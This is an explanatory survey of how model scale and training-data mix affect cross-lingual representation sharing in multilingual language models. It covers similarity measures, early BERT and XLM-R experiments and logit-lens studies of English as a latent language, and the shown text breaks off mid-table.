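# How model scale and training-data mix affect the sharing of representations across languages

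## What it means for languages to share representations, and how sharing is measured

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that learns to predict text in many languages. Nothing in the usual training objective links "dog" to "chien", but researchers often find that a sentence and its translation produce similar internal states in the model, at least partway through the computation. This sharing is the standard explanation for cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task from English examples and can then do it in French or Turkish. The amount of sharing varies widely between models, probably because of differences in model size, the proportions of languages in the training text, and the presence of translations in that text.

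### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model works on tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The vocabulary of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 of them. For each token in the input the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

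new vector of token i = old vector of token i + f(old vectors of tokens 1 to i)

Here f is the function the layer has learned. An attention step inside the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The vector keeps the same number of entries through every layer. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers and the largest has 80. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

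A token's representation at a given layer is its vector at that layer. Researchers usually average the vectors of a sentence's tokens to get one vector for the whole sentence. A neuron is a single number in the model's computations that changes with the input.

### The usual layer pattern

In most multilingual models that researchers have examined, representations of different languages are distinct in the first layers, become more similar in the middle and diverge again towards the end. Wendler and colleagues call these stages the input space, the concept space and the output space. A plausible explanation is that the early layers have to reassemble words from fragments of one language's spelling and the last layers have to choose a token that suits the language of the text, while the middle layers do neither. The shared space is the region of the middle layers in which texts with the same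 meaning have similar representations.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained 24-layer models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, then looked for language-specific neurons, whose activity predicts which language the text is in. The 1,000 most predictive neurons were mainly in the first few and last few layers. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60% of all neurons were nearly useless for telling the two languages apart. This pattern can also appear when English doesn't dominate the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in sharing across layers, measured by an entropy score for features, in a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

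The pattern is a matter of degree, though. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in from its averaged vector. The F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88, so language identity is still present in the middle layers. The language-specific start is also open to doubt, since *CLaS-Bench* (2026) places the language-specific material of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in layers 16 to 32 and treats the early layers as language-agnostic.

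A vector with thousands of entries has room to encode both meaning and language. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show how, by training classifiers to identify the language from vectors in the middle layers of several models. Classifiers that used only the few directions along which the vectors vary most did no better than chance, while those that used the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time.

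### Three questions under one name

"Sharing" can mean at least three things. The first is cross-lingual alignment, in which a text and its translation get similar vectors. The second is overlap in the neurons or features that the two texts activate. The third is a latent language, the language that the model's middle layers most resemble regardless of the input and output languages.

A model can score high on one of these and low on another. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), similarity between languages reaches 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers of BLOOM, an open model for 46 languages, while the probability of English words stays below 0.1. English dominates most layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, yet its languages mix more thoroughly in the space of vectors. Holmström and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.63 against 0.40 for the BLOOM model of similar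 size. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features across languages, but that these features connect more strongly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

### Cosine similarity and the narrow cone

The simplest measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

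cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This number is misleading on its own because the vectors in a language model are not spread out evenly. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that two randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. The vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined the most anisotropic layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two related models and traced most of the average cosine to between one and three of the 768 dimensions.

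For example, suppose that every sentence vector is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that carries the sentence's meaning. Two unrelated sentences, whose meaning vectors are perpendicular, have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990. A good translation pair, whose meaning vectors have a cosine of 0.8, has an overall cosine of 100.8/101, or 0.998, which is only 0.008 higher. These proportions are realistic. In the 21 models of Holmström and colleagues, random pairs had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where sharing peaked.

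The remedy is a baseline. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, define the cosine gap:

cosine gap = mean cosine of translation pairs − mean cosine of all pairs

Researchers also count how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Crowding among the representations affects this measure less, because only the ranking of the candidates matters.

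High similarity between translations is convincing evidence of shared representations only if it exceeds the similarity between random sentence pairs, and by more than it does in an untrained model. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, the cosine similarity between English sentences and their Finnish translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6 and stayed high until layer 22, but random English–Finnish pairs followed the same curve at a lower level. An untrained model also had a gap between the two curves, perhaps because names look alike in both languages, so the gap alone is weak evidence of sharing.

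Text length can also distort cosine similarity. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that when vectors cluster together, the cosine between averaged vectors grows with the number of tokens, regardless of content. In the model Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in cosine for English–French pairs and 33% for English–German pairs.

### Measures that ignore rotation

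Cosine similarity also assumes that both languages use the same axes. If the vectors for French sentences were arranged exactly like the English ones but rotated by ninety degrees, the cosine between every sentence and its translation could be near zero. Correlation-based measures handle this by comparing whole sets of sentences.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one direction in the English vectors and one in the French vectors along which the sentences line up in the most strongly correlated way. It then looks for the next best pair of directions, uncorrelated with the pair before, and so on. If the p pairs have correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, the usual score is their mean:

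CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

A variant, PWCCA, replaces the plain mean with one weighted toward the directions that matter more in the representation. The CCA score stays the same under any invertible linear change to either set of vectors, such as rotating, stretching or skewing it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between representations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are sentences. The test portion of FLORES-200, a widely used test set, has 1,012 sentences, too few for CCA on vectors of 4,096 entries. Leino and Tiedemann used 20,000 sentence pairs for vectors of 2,048 entries. Their PWCCA score peaked near 0.7, well above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs, which is much better evidence of sharing than their cosines.

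Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the vectors of the English sentences, one per row, and Y holds the vectors of their translations, both after subtracting each column's mean. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine between two tables, one of how similar each English sentence is to every other English sentence and the other of the same similarities for French. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating the vectors or scaling them uniformly leaves it unchanged, but stretching them unevenly changes it.

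CKA sometimes fails to detect similarity between languages. In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) trained three models that differed only in how they normalise their layers. In one of them, CKA dropped to about zero from the middle layer upwards. Yet that model transferred from English to French and Bulgarian just as well as the other two, and in those same layers a nearest-neighbour search still picked the right French translation out of 10,000 candidates more than half the time. Del and Fishel's alternative, average neuron-wise correlation, correlates each neuron's activity on the English sentences with its activity on the translations, then averages over neurons. Neurons can be compared directly because both languages pass through the same network, so there is no rotation to undo.

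Later comparisons support the doubts about CKA, at least as a predictor of transfer. Idris and colleagues ran 816 transfer experiments among twelve African languages and found an average rank correlation with transfer of 0.41 for the cosine gap but only 0.10 for CKA. Across 21 models, Holmström and colleagues found correlations of 0.14 for CKA, 0.84 for neuron-wise correlation and 0.90 for interlingual local overlap, which records how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages. Mitra and Kumar, however, recommend CKA as the default because text length hardly affects it. No single measure both predicts transfer well and resists the effects of text length.

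Comparing models is even harder than comparing languages within one model. In recognising names, Idris and colleagues found that a larger cosine gap went with better transfer within each of their three models (correlations of 0.37 to 0.60). When they pooled the models, the correlation became negative (−0.18). The model with the largest gaps happened to be the worst at the task. Any claim that larger models share more also depends on comparing models, so differences in how well they perform the task could distort it in the same way.

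### Features, dictionaries and their overlap

To ask whether two languages use the same parts of a model, one needs a sensible list of parts. Neurons make a poor list, since a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention one that reacted to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore train a dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

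x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature. The number f(x) is how active that feature is on the given text, and it is zero for nearly all features. The term b is a constant. A sparse autoencoder, one common type of dictionary, reconstructs a layer's vector from that same vector. A transcoder, another type, learns to reproduce what the model's feed-forward neurons compute. Each feature tends to represent one recognisable concept. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues found features in Llama-3-8B that respond to plural nouns, or to the past tense, in many languages.

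Feature overlap, or intersection over union, compares the set A of features active on a text with the set B active on its translation:

overlap = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B or both)

If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 120 on its French translation, and 40 on both, the union is 100 + 120 − 40 = 180 and the overlap is 40/180, or 0.22. An unrelated French paragraph might also activate 120 features, 20 of which are active on the English one, giving an overlap of 20/200, or 0.10. Those 20 features don't reflect shared meaning and may instead track position in the text or be noise from an imperfect dictionary. Only the excess of 0.22 over 0.10 is evidence of a common representation of the content. A second model with an overlap of 0.30 on translations and 0.25 on unrelated texts would show weaker evidence of sharing despite its higher raw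 score. Lindsey and colleagues therefore report results for unrelated paragraphs alongside translated ones.

Overlap also rises with text length, as Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed in *Circuits Updates*. To test whether stray activations were accumulating, they compared only the first and only the last sentences of English–French paragraph pairs. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations, and less when they were unrelated. If stray activations explained the rise, first and last sentences should have overlapped equally in both cases, so the model probably builds a fuller shared representation as it reads. The result is preliminary, but it means that overlap scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

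The measured overlap also depends on which features are counted. Brinkmann and colleagues kept only the 32 features with the most influence on a given grammatical concept in each language, and found overlaps of up to 50%. That figure cannot be compared directly with an overlap calculated from all the features active on a paragraph.

### The logit lens

For the latent language the common tool is the logit lens. It applies the output matrix U, which the model uses only after its last layer, to the vector h at some earlier layer:

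probabilities at layer j = softmax(U h at layer j)

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts with one obvious next word, such as the Chinese translation of the French "fleur". At each layer, they measured the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent. In the middle layers, the English word ("flower") was more probable, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the final layer.

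Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as holding concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, a weaker claim than saying the model translates into English first. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens, the tool they used, fails to produce plausible words for some models, including BLOOM. Other probes of latent language sometimes give different results from the logit lens.

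### Scale and data mix

Scale and data mix are the main candidates for explaining how much a model shares representations across languages. Scale is the model's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Data mix is the proportion of each language, and of parallel data (texts paired with their translations), in the training text. The total amount of text is a separate quantity, and it determines how much text a given proportion represents. English makes up 89.70% of Llama 2's training data and German only 0.17%, but 0.17% of two trillion tokens is still 3.4 billion.

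Released models make it hard to separate the effects of scale and data mix. Within a family such as BLOOM, the models differ in size but share the same training data, so comparing them can isolate the effect of scale, though only for that mix. Models from different families differ in several ways at once. Holmström and colleagues found little sharing in BLOOM with 560 million parameters and, on one of their measures, strong sharing in Qwen3 with 600 million. This difference could be due to Qwen3's larger training set (about 36 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as BLOOM's), its different data mix, or its different architecture.

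Developers often don't disclose the mix of languages in their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of their training data, but only two adequately disclosed its composition by language. The audit gave Llama 2 credit for disclosing this composition, but not Llama 3.1. Alibaba has not published the proportions for Qwen3 or, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes, the total amount of training data for Qwen3.8. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimate the mix by having a model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the languages. For Llama 2, whose mix is published, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 to 0.80. Such estimates are accurate enough to show that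 a model leans towards English, but too coarse to show what a few percentage points more of French would do. To measure that, researchers have to train their own models that differ in a single respect, and the cost keeps these models small.

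## Early experiments with small multilingual models, 2019–2022

Most early research on shared representations studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas models such as Llama 2 predict the next token. Google trained BERT's multilingual version, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Some researchers concluded from experiments on models of roughly this size or smaller that larger models might share less across languages, but evidence from much larger models has since complicated this view.

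### Transfer without translated text

The training data for multilingual BERT contained no sentences paired with their translations and no markers of which language a text was in. The model was nevertheless good at zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which means applying a task learned in one language to another without any examples of the task in the second language. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested this with part-of-speech tagging. After training on tagged Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, the model tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never seen a tagged word in Hindi's Devanagari script. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found multilingual BERT competitive with the best published zero-shot methods on five tasks covering 39 languages.

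Transfer was uneven across languages. A tagger trained on English reached 87% accuracy on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the reason, since Bulgarian, like English, usually puts the verb before the object, while Japanese puts it after.

"How Multilingual Is Multilingual BERT?" (2019) compared the model's vectors for 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences. It computed the average difference between the German vector and the English vector in each pair, then added this average to each English vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German vector was the correct translation more than half the time. So the two languages lay in separate regions, but the sentences within each region were arranged in much the same way.

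Pires and colleagues guessed that numbers, web addresses and other strings common to many languages acted as anchors, pulling the words around them into a shared space. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with "Fake-English", which they made by shifting every character of English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English has the grammar and word frequencies of English but no character in common with any other language. They trained BERT models on pairs of languages and tested them on XNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in Hindi, so anchors were evidently not the main cause of the shared space.

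*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) found that sharing parameters across languages was very important for transfer between them. The study trained 8-layer models on English and one other language. When each language had its own embeddings (the initial token vectors) and its own copy of the lower six layers, XNLI accuracy fell from about 68% to 36% in Russian and 34% in Chinese, where guessing gives 33%. The study also trained a separate model for each language and found that a rotation aligned their representations fairly well. If separate models already learn similarly structured representations for different languages, a single model needs to learn less to align them.

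### The capacity argument

Wu and colleagues suggested that models share representations across languages because sharing saves parameters. Suppose that predicting English well takes 1,000 learned patterns, that French also takes 1,000, and that 800 of these could serve both languages. A model would need room for 2,000 patterns to learn the languages separately, but only 1,200 if it shared the common ones. A model with room for 1,500 would therefore predict both languages better by sharing, while one with room for 3,000 could keep them separate. By this reasoning, a larger model trained on the same text might share less.

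Larger models have room for separate representations of each language, but training won't necessarily produce them, because a pattern learned from two languages has more examples behind it whatever the model's size. K and colleagues found some evidence against the prediction that larger models share less. They trained 12-layer models of different widths on Fake-English and Russian, then trained them on XNLI in Fake-English and measured how much accuracy dropped in Russian. The drop was 18.9 points with 4 million parameters, 15.0 with 12 million, 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million, so transfer improved with size and then levelled off. Depth had a clearer effect. At roughly 135 million parameters, the drop was 21.6 points with one layer and 11.3 with 24.

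### Breaking multilinguality in a very small BERT

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, directly tested the capacity argument. They shrank BERT to under a million parameters by cutting its vectors from 768 entries to 64 and keeping one attention head, but did not change the number of layers. They trained it on a simplified English New Testament of 17,000 sentences and 228,000 words, plus a Fake-English copy. They made the copy by adding 2,048 to the index of every token, so each English token had exactly one counterpart. A model took less than 40 minutes to train on one graphics card, so they could repeat every experiment with five random starting points.

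Their multilinguality score averages four accuracies:

μ = (τ₀ + τ₈ + ρ₀ + ρ₈) / 4

τ is how often a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation, ρ is the same measure for sentences, and the subscripts give the layer (0 is the embeddings). The unmodified model scored 0.88, 0.79, 0.16 and 0.97 on the four measures, for an average of 0.70.

Dufter and Schütze then removed things the two languages shared. BERT adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the sentence, and one variant gave each language its own position vectors and its own vectors for marking segments of the input. Another variant gave each language its own special tokens, such as the marker for a hidden word. During training, BERT normally replaces some of the words it has to predict with random ones, which can come from the other language, and a third variant switched this off. To test the effect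 of capacity, Dufter and Schütze restored BERT's original width, which gives roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

| Change | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random replacement | 0.68 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| Larger model | 0.58 |
| Larger model, separate position vectors | 0.01 |
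| Larger model, all three changes | 0.00 |
| Fake-English with reversed word order | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for each language | 0.25 |

The larger model with all three changes had no measurable multilinguality left, yet it fitted its training text better than any other model in the experiment. Dufter and Schütze concluded that a limited number of parameters is one of the things BERT needs to become multilingual. Their results support a weaker claim, that extra capacity did serious damage only when the languages also had less in common. Increasing size alone lowered the multilinguality score only from 0.70 to 0.58. Word translation got worse at both layers, while sentence retrieval improved at layer 0 and stayed at 0.97 at layer 8.

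The larger model was also close to memorising its training text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 9 on the training text for the small model, 2 for the larger one and 1 when the larger one had all three changes. On unseen text, perplexity rose from 217 for the small model to 261 and 307 for the other two. Dufter and Schütze also trained the larger model at a much lower learning rate, so size wasn't the only difference.

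In both models, multilinguality appeared late in training, when the fit to the training text had nearly stopped improving. In the larger model, most of it appeared after performance on unseen text had begun to decline. The small model reached high scores much earlier, so a comparison made partway through training could make a large model look less multilingual than it would eventually become.

To check their findings on real languages, Dufter and Schütze trained full-width BERT models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia, using up to a gigabyte of text per language. The three changes cut XNLI accuracy from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, while English accuracy barely changed. All of these models were the same size, so the evidence on capacity comes only from the experiments on Bible text.

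### Altered copies of four languages

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, repeated the artificial-language approach with much more data. They took about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of English, French, Hindi and Arabic, and made altered copies with a new script, reversed word order, random word order, or the typical word order of another language. They trained an 8-layer model on each original together with one altered copy. For each task, they then trained one version of the model in the original language and another in the altered one, and tested both in the altered language. A difference in scores near zero means almost perfect transfer.

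Changing only the script gave an average difference of −1.0 points on XNLI, −1.9 on recognising names and −0.4 on part-of-speech tagging. Reversing the word order instead gave −10.2, −49.1 and −30.2. This agrees with the Bible experiment, where reversing word order almost eliminated multilinguality.

Combining changes modified the earlier conclusion about vocabulary by showing that shared words, which matter little when two languages are otherwise alike, can matter a great deal when the languages differ in other ways. For English, reversing the word order while keeping the script lowered part-of-speech tagging scores by only 0.7 points, but reversing it and changing the script lowered them by 42.7. Since real languages with different scripts usually also differ in word order, the Fake-English experiments probably understated the importance of vocabulary.

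Deshpande and colleagues also varied the source of the text. The altered copy, always in a new script, contained the same sentences as the original (parallel data), different sentences from Wikipedia, or different sentences from the wider web. They measured word alignment, which is how often the nearest neighbour of an English token's embedding was that of its counterpart in the copy.

| Text used for the altered copy | XNLI | Names | Part of speech | Word alignment (English only) |
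|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 90.0% |
| Different sentences, Wikipedia | −1.8 | −4.9 | −0.7 | 43.0% |
| Different sentences, web | −5.9 | −22.0 | −4.2 | 11.8% |

Parallel data helped on every task, but the gain over other Wikipedia text was small, at 3.0 points on names and under one point on the other two tasks. Switching to web text lowered the score on names by 17 points, so similarity of subject and style seems to have mattered more than having the same sentences. Word alignment, however, fell by half when the sentences differed. Dufter and Schütze saw a similarly large fall in their multilinguality score, from 0.70 to 0.25, when they gave each language a different half of the text, although halving the text also made their models fit it less well. Parallel data evidently affects measures of representation more than it affects task accuracy.

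Deshpande and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between word alignment and transfer on XNLI, and argued that training should explicitly aim for alignment. The correlation is based on only six variants of English. Their parallel data was also unusually tidy, since every English word had exactly one counterpart in the variant. The model never saw a sentence next to its translation, whereas a large generative model can if developers add translated pairs to its training text.

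### The curse of multilinguality

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a masked language model from Facebook (now Meta) that covers 100 languages. The researchers also trained models of one fixed size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 improved results, especially for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Urdu, which benefit from patterns learned from other languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all languages. Average XNLI accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

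"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" reports that a model for 30 languages matched one for 7 when its vectors were widened from 768 entries to 960. A width of 1,152 was not enough for 100 languages, which the paper attributes partly to the vocabulary, fixed at 150,000 tokens and so spread more thinly. Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the rest of the model was narrowed to keep the total number of parameters constant.

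The data mix decides which languages get this limited capacity. If language i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the available text, XLM-R's training draws on it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + …)

The exponent α controls how often training text is sampled from each language. With α = 1, languages are sampled in proportion to how much text they have, and smaller values increase the share of the rarer ones. For two languages with 99% and 1% of the text, α = 0.3 raises the smaller one's share to about 20%. Conneau and colleagues found that higher values helped English and French while lower values helped Swahili and Urdu, and they chose 0.3 as the best compromise.

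The curse of multilinguality concerns accuracy, whereas the capacity argument concerns how much a model shares between languages. Extra parameters improved cross-lingual results, but this does not refute the capacity argument, because a model with too few parameters could share a great deal between languages and still do badly in all of them. Dufter and Schütze saw no contradiction between the two. They read the curse as evidence that a model needs a minimum number of parameters, and their own results as a sign that too many can also do harm.

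Scaling XLM-R beyond 550 million parameters improved accuracy in every language but did not make transfer from English any more complete, which is the same levelling off that K and colleagues had found. Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, trained models with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters on the same text as the original. After training on English examples only, the 550-million-parameter model averaged 80.9% accuracy on XNLI, the 3.5-billion model 82.3% and the largest 83.1%. English improved just as much as the other languages. By their figures, accuracy in the other 14 languages trailed English by 10.3 points in the smallest XLM-R (270 million parameters), then by 8.8, 9.0 and 9.1 points as size increased.

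### The first comparison of representations across sizes

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of sharing, so researchers next compared the representations themselves. They started from *First Align, then Predict*, in which Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) concluded that the lower layers of multilingual BERT align the languages and the upper layers make the prediction. Muller and colleagues reset two layers at a time to random values, then trained the model on a task in English. Resetting the lowest two layers lowered parsing accuracy by only 1.0 point in English but by 15.8 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two lowered it by 0.1 points in English and raised it by 1.0 in the other languages. Similarity between English and Russian representations, measured with CKA, rose until layer 5 and then declined.

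Del and Fishel asked whether larger models follow the same pattern. Since CKA had failed on one of their own models, they used average neuron-wise correlation:

ANC = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|) / n

where rᵢ is neuron i's correlation between the two languages. The absolute value is there because a later layer can reverse a neuron's sign with a negative weight. They justified comparing neurons one by one by pointing to how transfer works: a classifier trained on English attaches a weight to each neuron, and those weights are useful in French only if the same neurons behave the same way there. A correlation also subtracts each neuron's average value, which removes the common component that inflates cosine similarity.

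They applied this measure to four sizes of XLM-R, from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and to five sizes of XGLM, from 564 million to 7.5 billion. XGLM is a family of models from Meta that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. In all nine models, similarity between English and other languages increased through the early layers and decreased towards the final ones. The pattern was not limited to BERT or to masked language models, and it persisted in a model with nearly a hundred times as many parameters as BERT.

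Del and Fishel did not conclude whether similarity rose or fell with size, and their set of models wasn't well suited to settling the question. The two largest XLM-R models were trained on about 0.5 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the 550-million-parameter version. The 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM covers 134 languages, while the other XGLM models cover 30. The number of layers also doesn't increase steadily with size, since the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM has 32 and the 2.9-billion-parameter one has 48. Languages still converged in the middle layers of a model with 10.7 billion parameters, which counts against a strong form of the capacity argument but is compatible with a moderate decline in sharing as size increases.

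### How far these results carry to current models

The finding that similarity rises and then falls across layers has held up best, and researchers still see this pattern in most multilingual models. The finding about excess capacity applies poorly to current models, which train on far more data per parameter. Dufter and Schütze's larger model had about one word of training text for every 200 parameters, while the smallest Qwen3 had about 60,000 tokens for every parameter. Dufter and Schütze doubted that anyone could in practice build a model with too many parameters for 104 Wikipedias. If the capacity argument is right, current models are still under pressure to share representations across languages, but it is not yet known whether that pressure weakens noticeably as they grow.

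Some of the other elements were specific to BERT. Models that predict the next token don't train by replacing words at random. Using separate position vectors was the most damaging single change to the small BERT's architecture, but it has no direct equivalent in Llama 2 and Qwen3, which encode the distance between tokens instead of adding a learned vector for each position.

Artificial copies of a language are also an imperfect guide, partly because these experiments gave the original and the copy equal amounts of text. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) revisited cloned English and found only weak generalisation between the two versions when they had equal shares of the training data and no shared vocabulary. An unequal mix made their representations more similar and improved performance. It also improved performance with English and French, but the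 link to more similar representations was less clear.

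## Which language the middle layers resemble, and how training data moves it, 2024–2026

If a sentence and its translation get similar vectors in a model's middle layers, those vectors might be equally close to every language or closer to one. English is the obvious candidate, since it dominates the training text of most large models. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 Estonian news article that says a chatbot "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment. Researchers began testing this idea in 2024. They found English in the middle layers of models trained mostly on English, and less of it in models trained on more text in other languages. By 2026 they were also questioning whether their tools measured a model's internal language.

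### How English appears in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, whose training text is 89.70% English and 0.13% Chinese (still 2.6 billion tokens). The logit lens turns a middle-layer vector into probabilities for the next token, but some tokens don't identify a language, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. So the researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word and chose words whose language was unmistakable. For Chinese, they used 139 single-token words from Llama 2's vocabulary whose English translations are also single tokens. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that start with the same token as their English translation.

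The study used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. The repetition task had the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only had to copy the last word. In the cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank test, the model saw two definitions with their answers and had to supply the answer to a third, such as something often given as a gift and found in gardens.

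For the French word "fleur", the procedure works like this:

1. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, after which the model should write 花, the Chinese word for "flower".
2. The quotation mark has a vector at every layer. Take the vector at one of them, say layer 20.
3. Rescale it as the model would rescale its final vector, then multiply it by the output matrix to get a score for every token.
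4. Convert the scores to probabilities and write down two of them, the probability of 花 and the probability of "flower".
5. Do the same at every other layer, which gives one curve for Chinese and one for English.

In the translation and cloze tasks, the English and Chinese curves both stayed near zero for the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and fell again, while Chinese rose slowly, overtook English and climbed steeply over the last five layers. In the early layers, the lens's probabilities were close to uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits against a maximum of 15. Entropy dropped to 1 or 2 bits as the English curve rose.

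The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The three models share one data mix, so this suggests that a tenfold increase in parameters alone does not remove the English phase.

The repetition task was a partial exception. Chinese rose alongside English, whereas English still came first for French, German and Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's vocabulary was responsible, since all of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Their check on Estonian does not fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when the smallest model copied Estonian words, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese had.

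### Closer to English than to Chinese

Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 translates into English first, partly because of a measure they call token energy. It compares how closely a vector aligns with the output vectors of all the tokens to how closely those output vectors align with one another, measuring alignment by squared cosines. A low value means that little of the vector affects the next-token probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese replaced English as the dominant language.

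The logit lens therefore doesn't show most of a middle-layer vector. The part it leaves out can hold context, the target language and details of meaning that no single English word expresses. On this interpretation, the model represents a concept that is somewhat closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model was trained on far more English.

A vector only needs to be somewhat closer to English for the lens output to look almost entirely English, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is exponential. If a vector gives "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 9, "flower" is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

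The tasks were deliberately simple, with single-word answers. Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, gave the same result as Llama 2, so the pattern isn't limited to one model family.

### The stronger claim: key decisions made in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, went further and argued that models reason in an English-centred way. They had four models write 720 sentences each, then checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens at an earlier layer. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because none of its words share a spelling with English.

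| Model | Languages in training, by their count | Mandarin words preceded by English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
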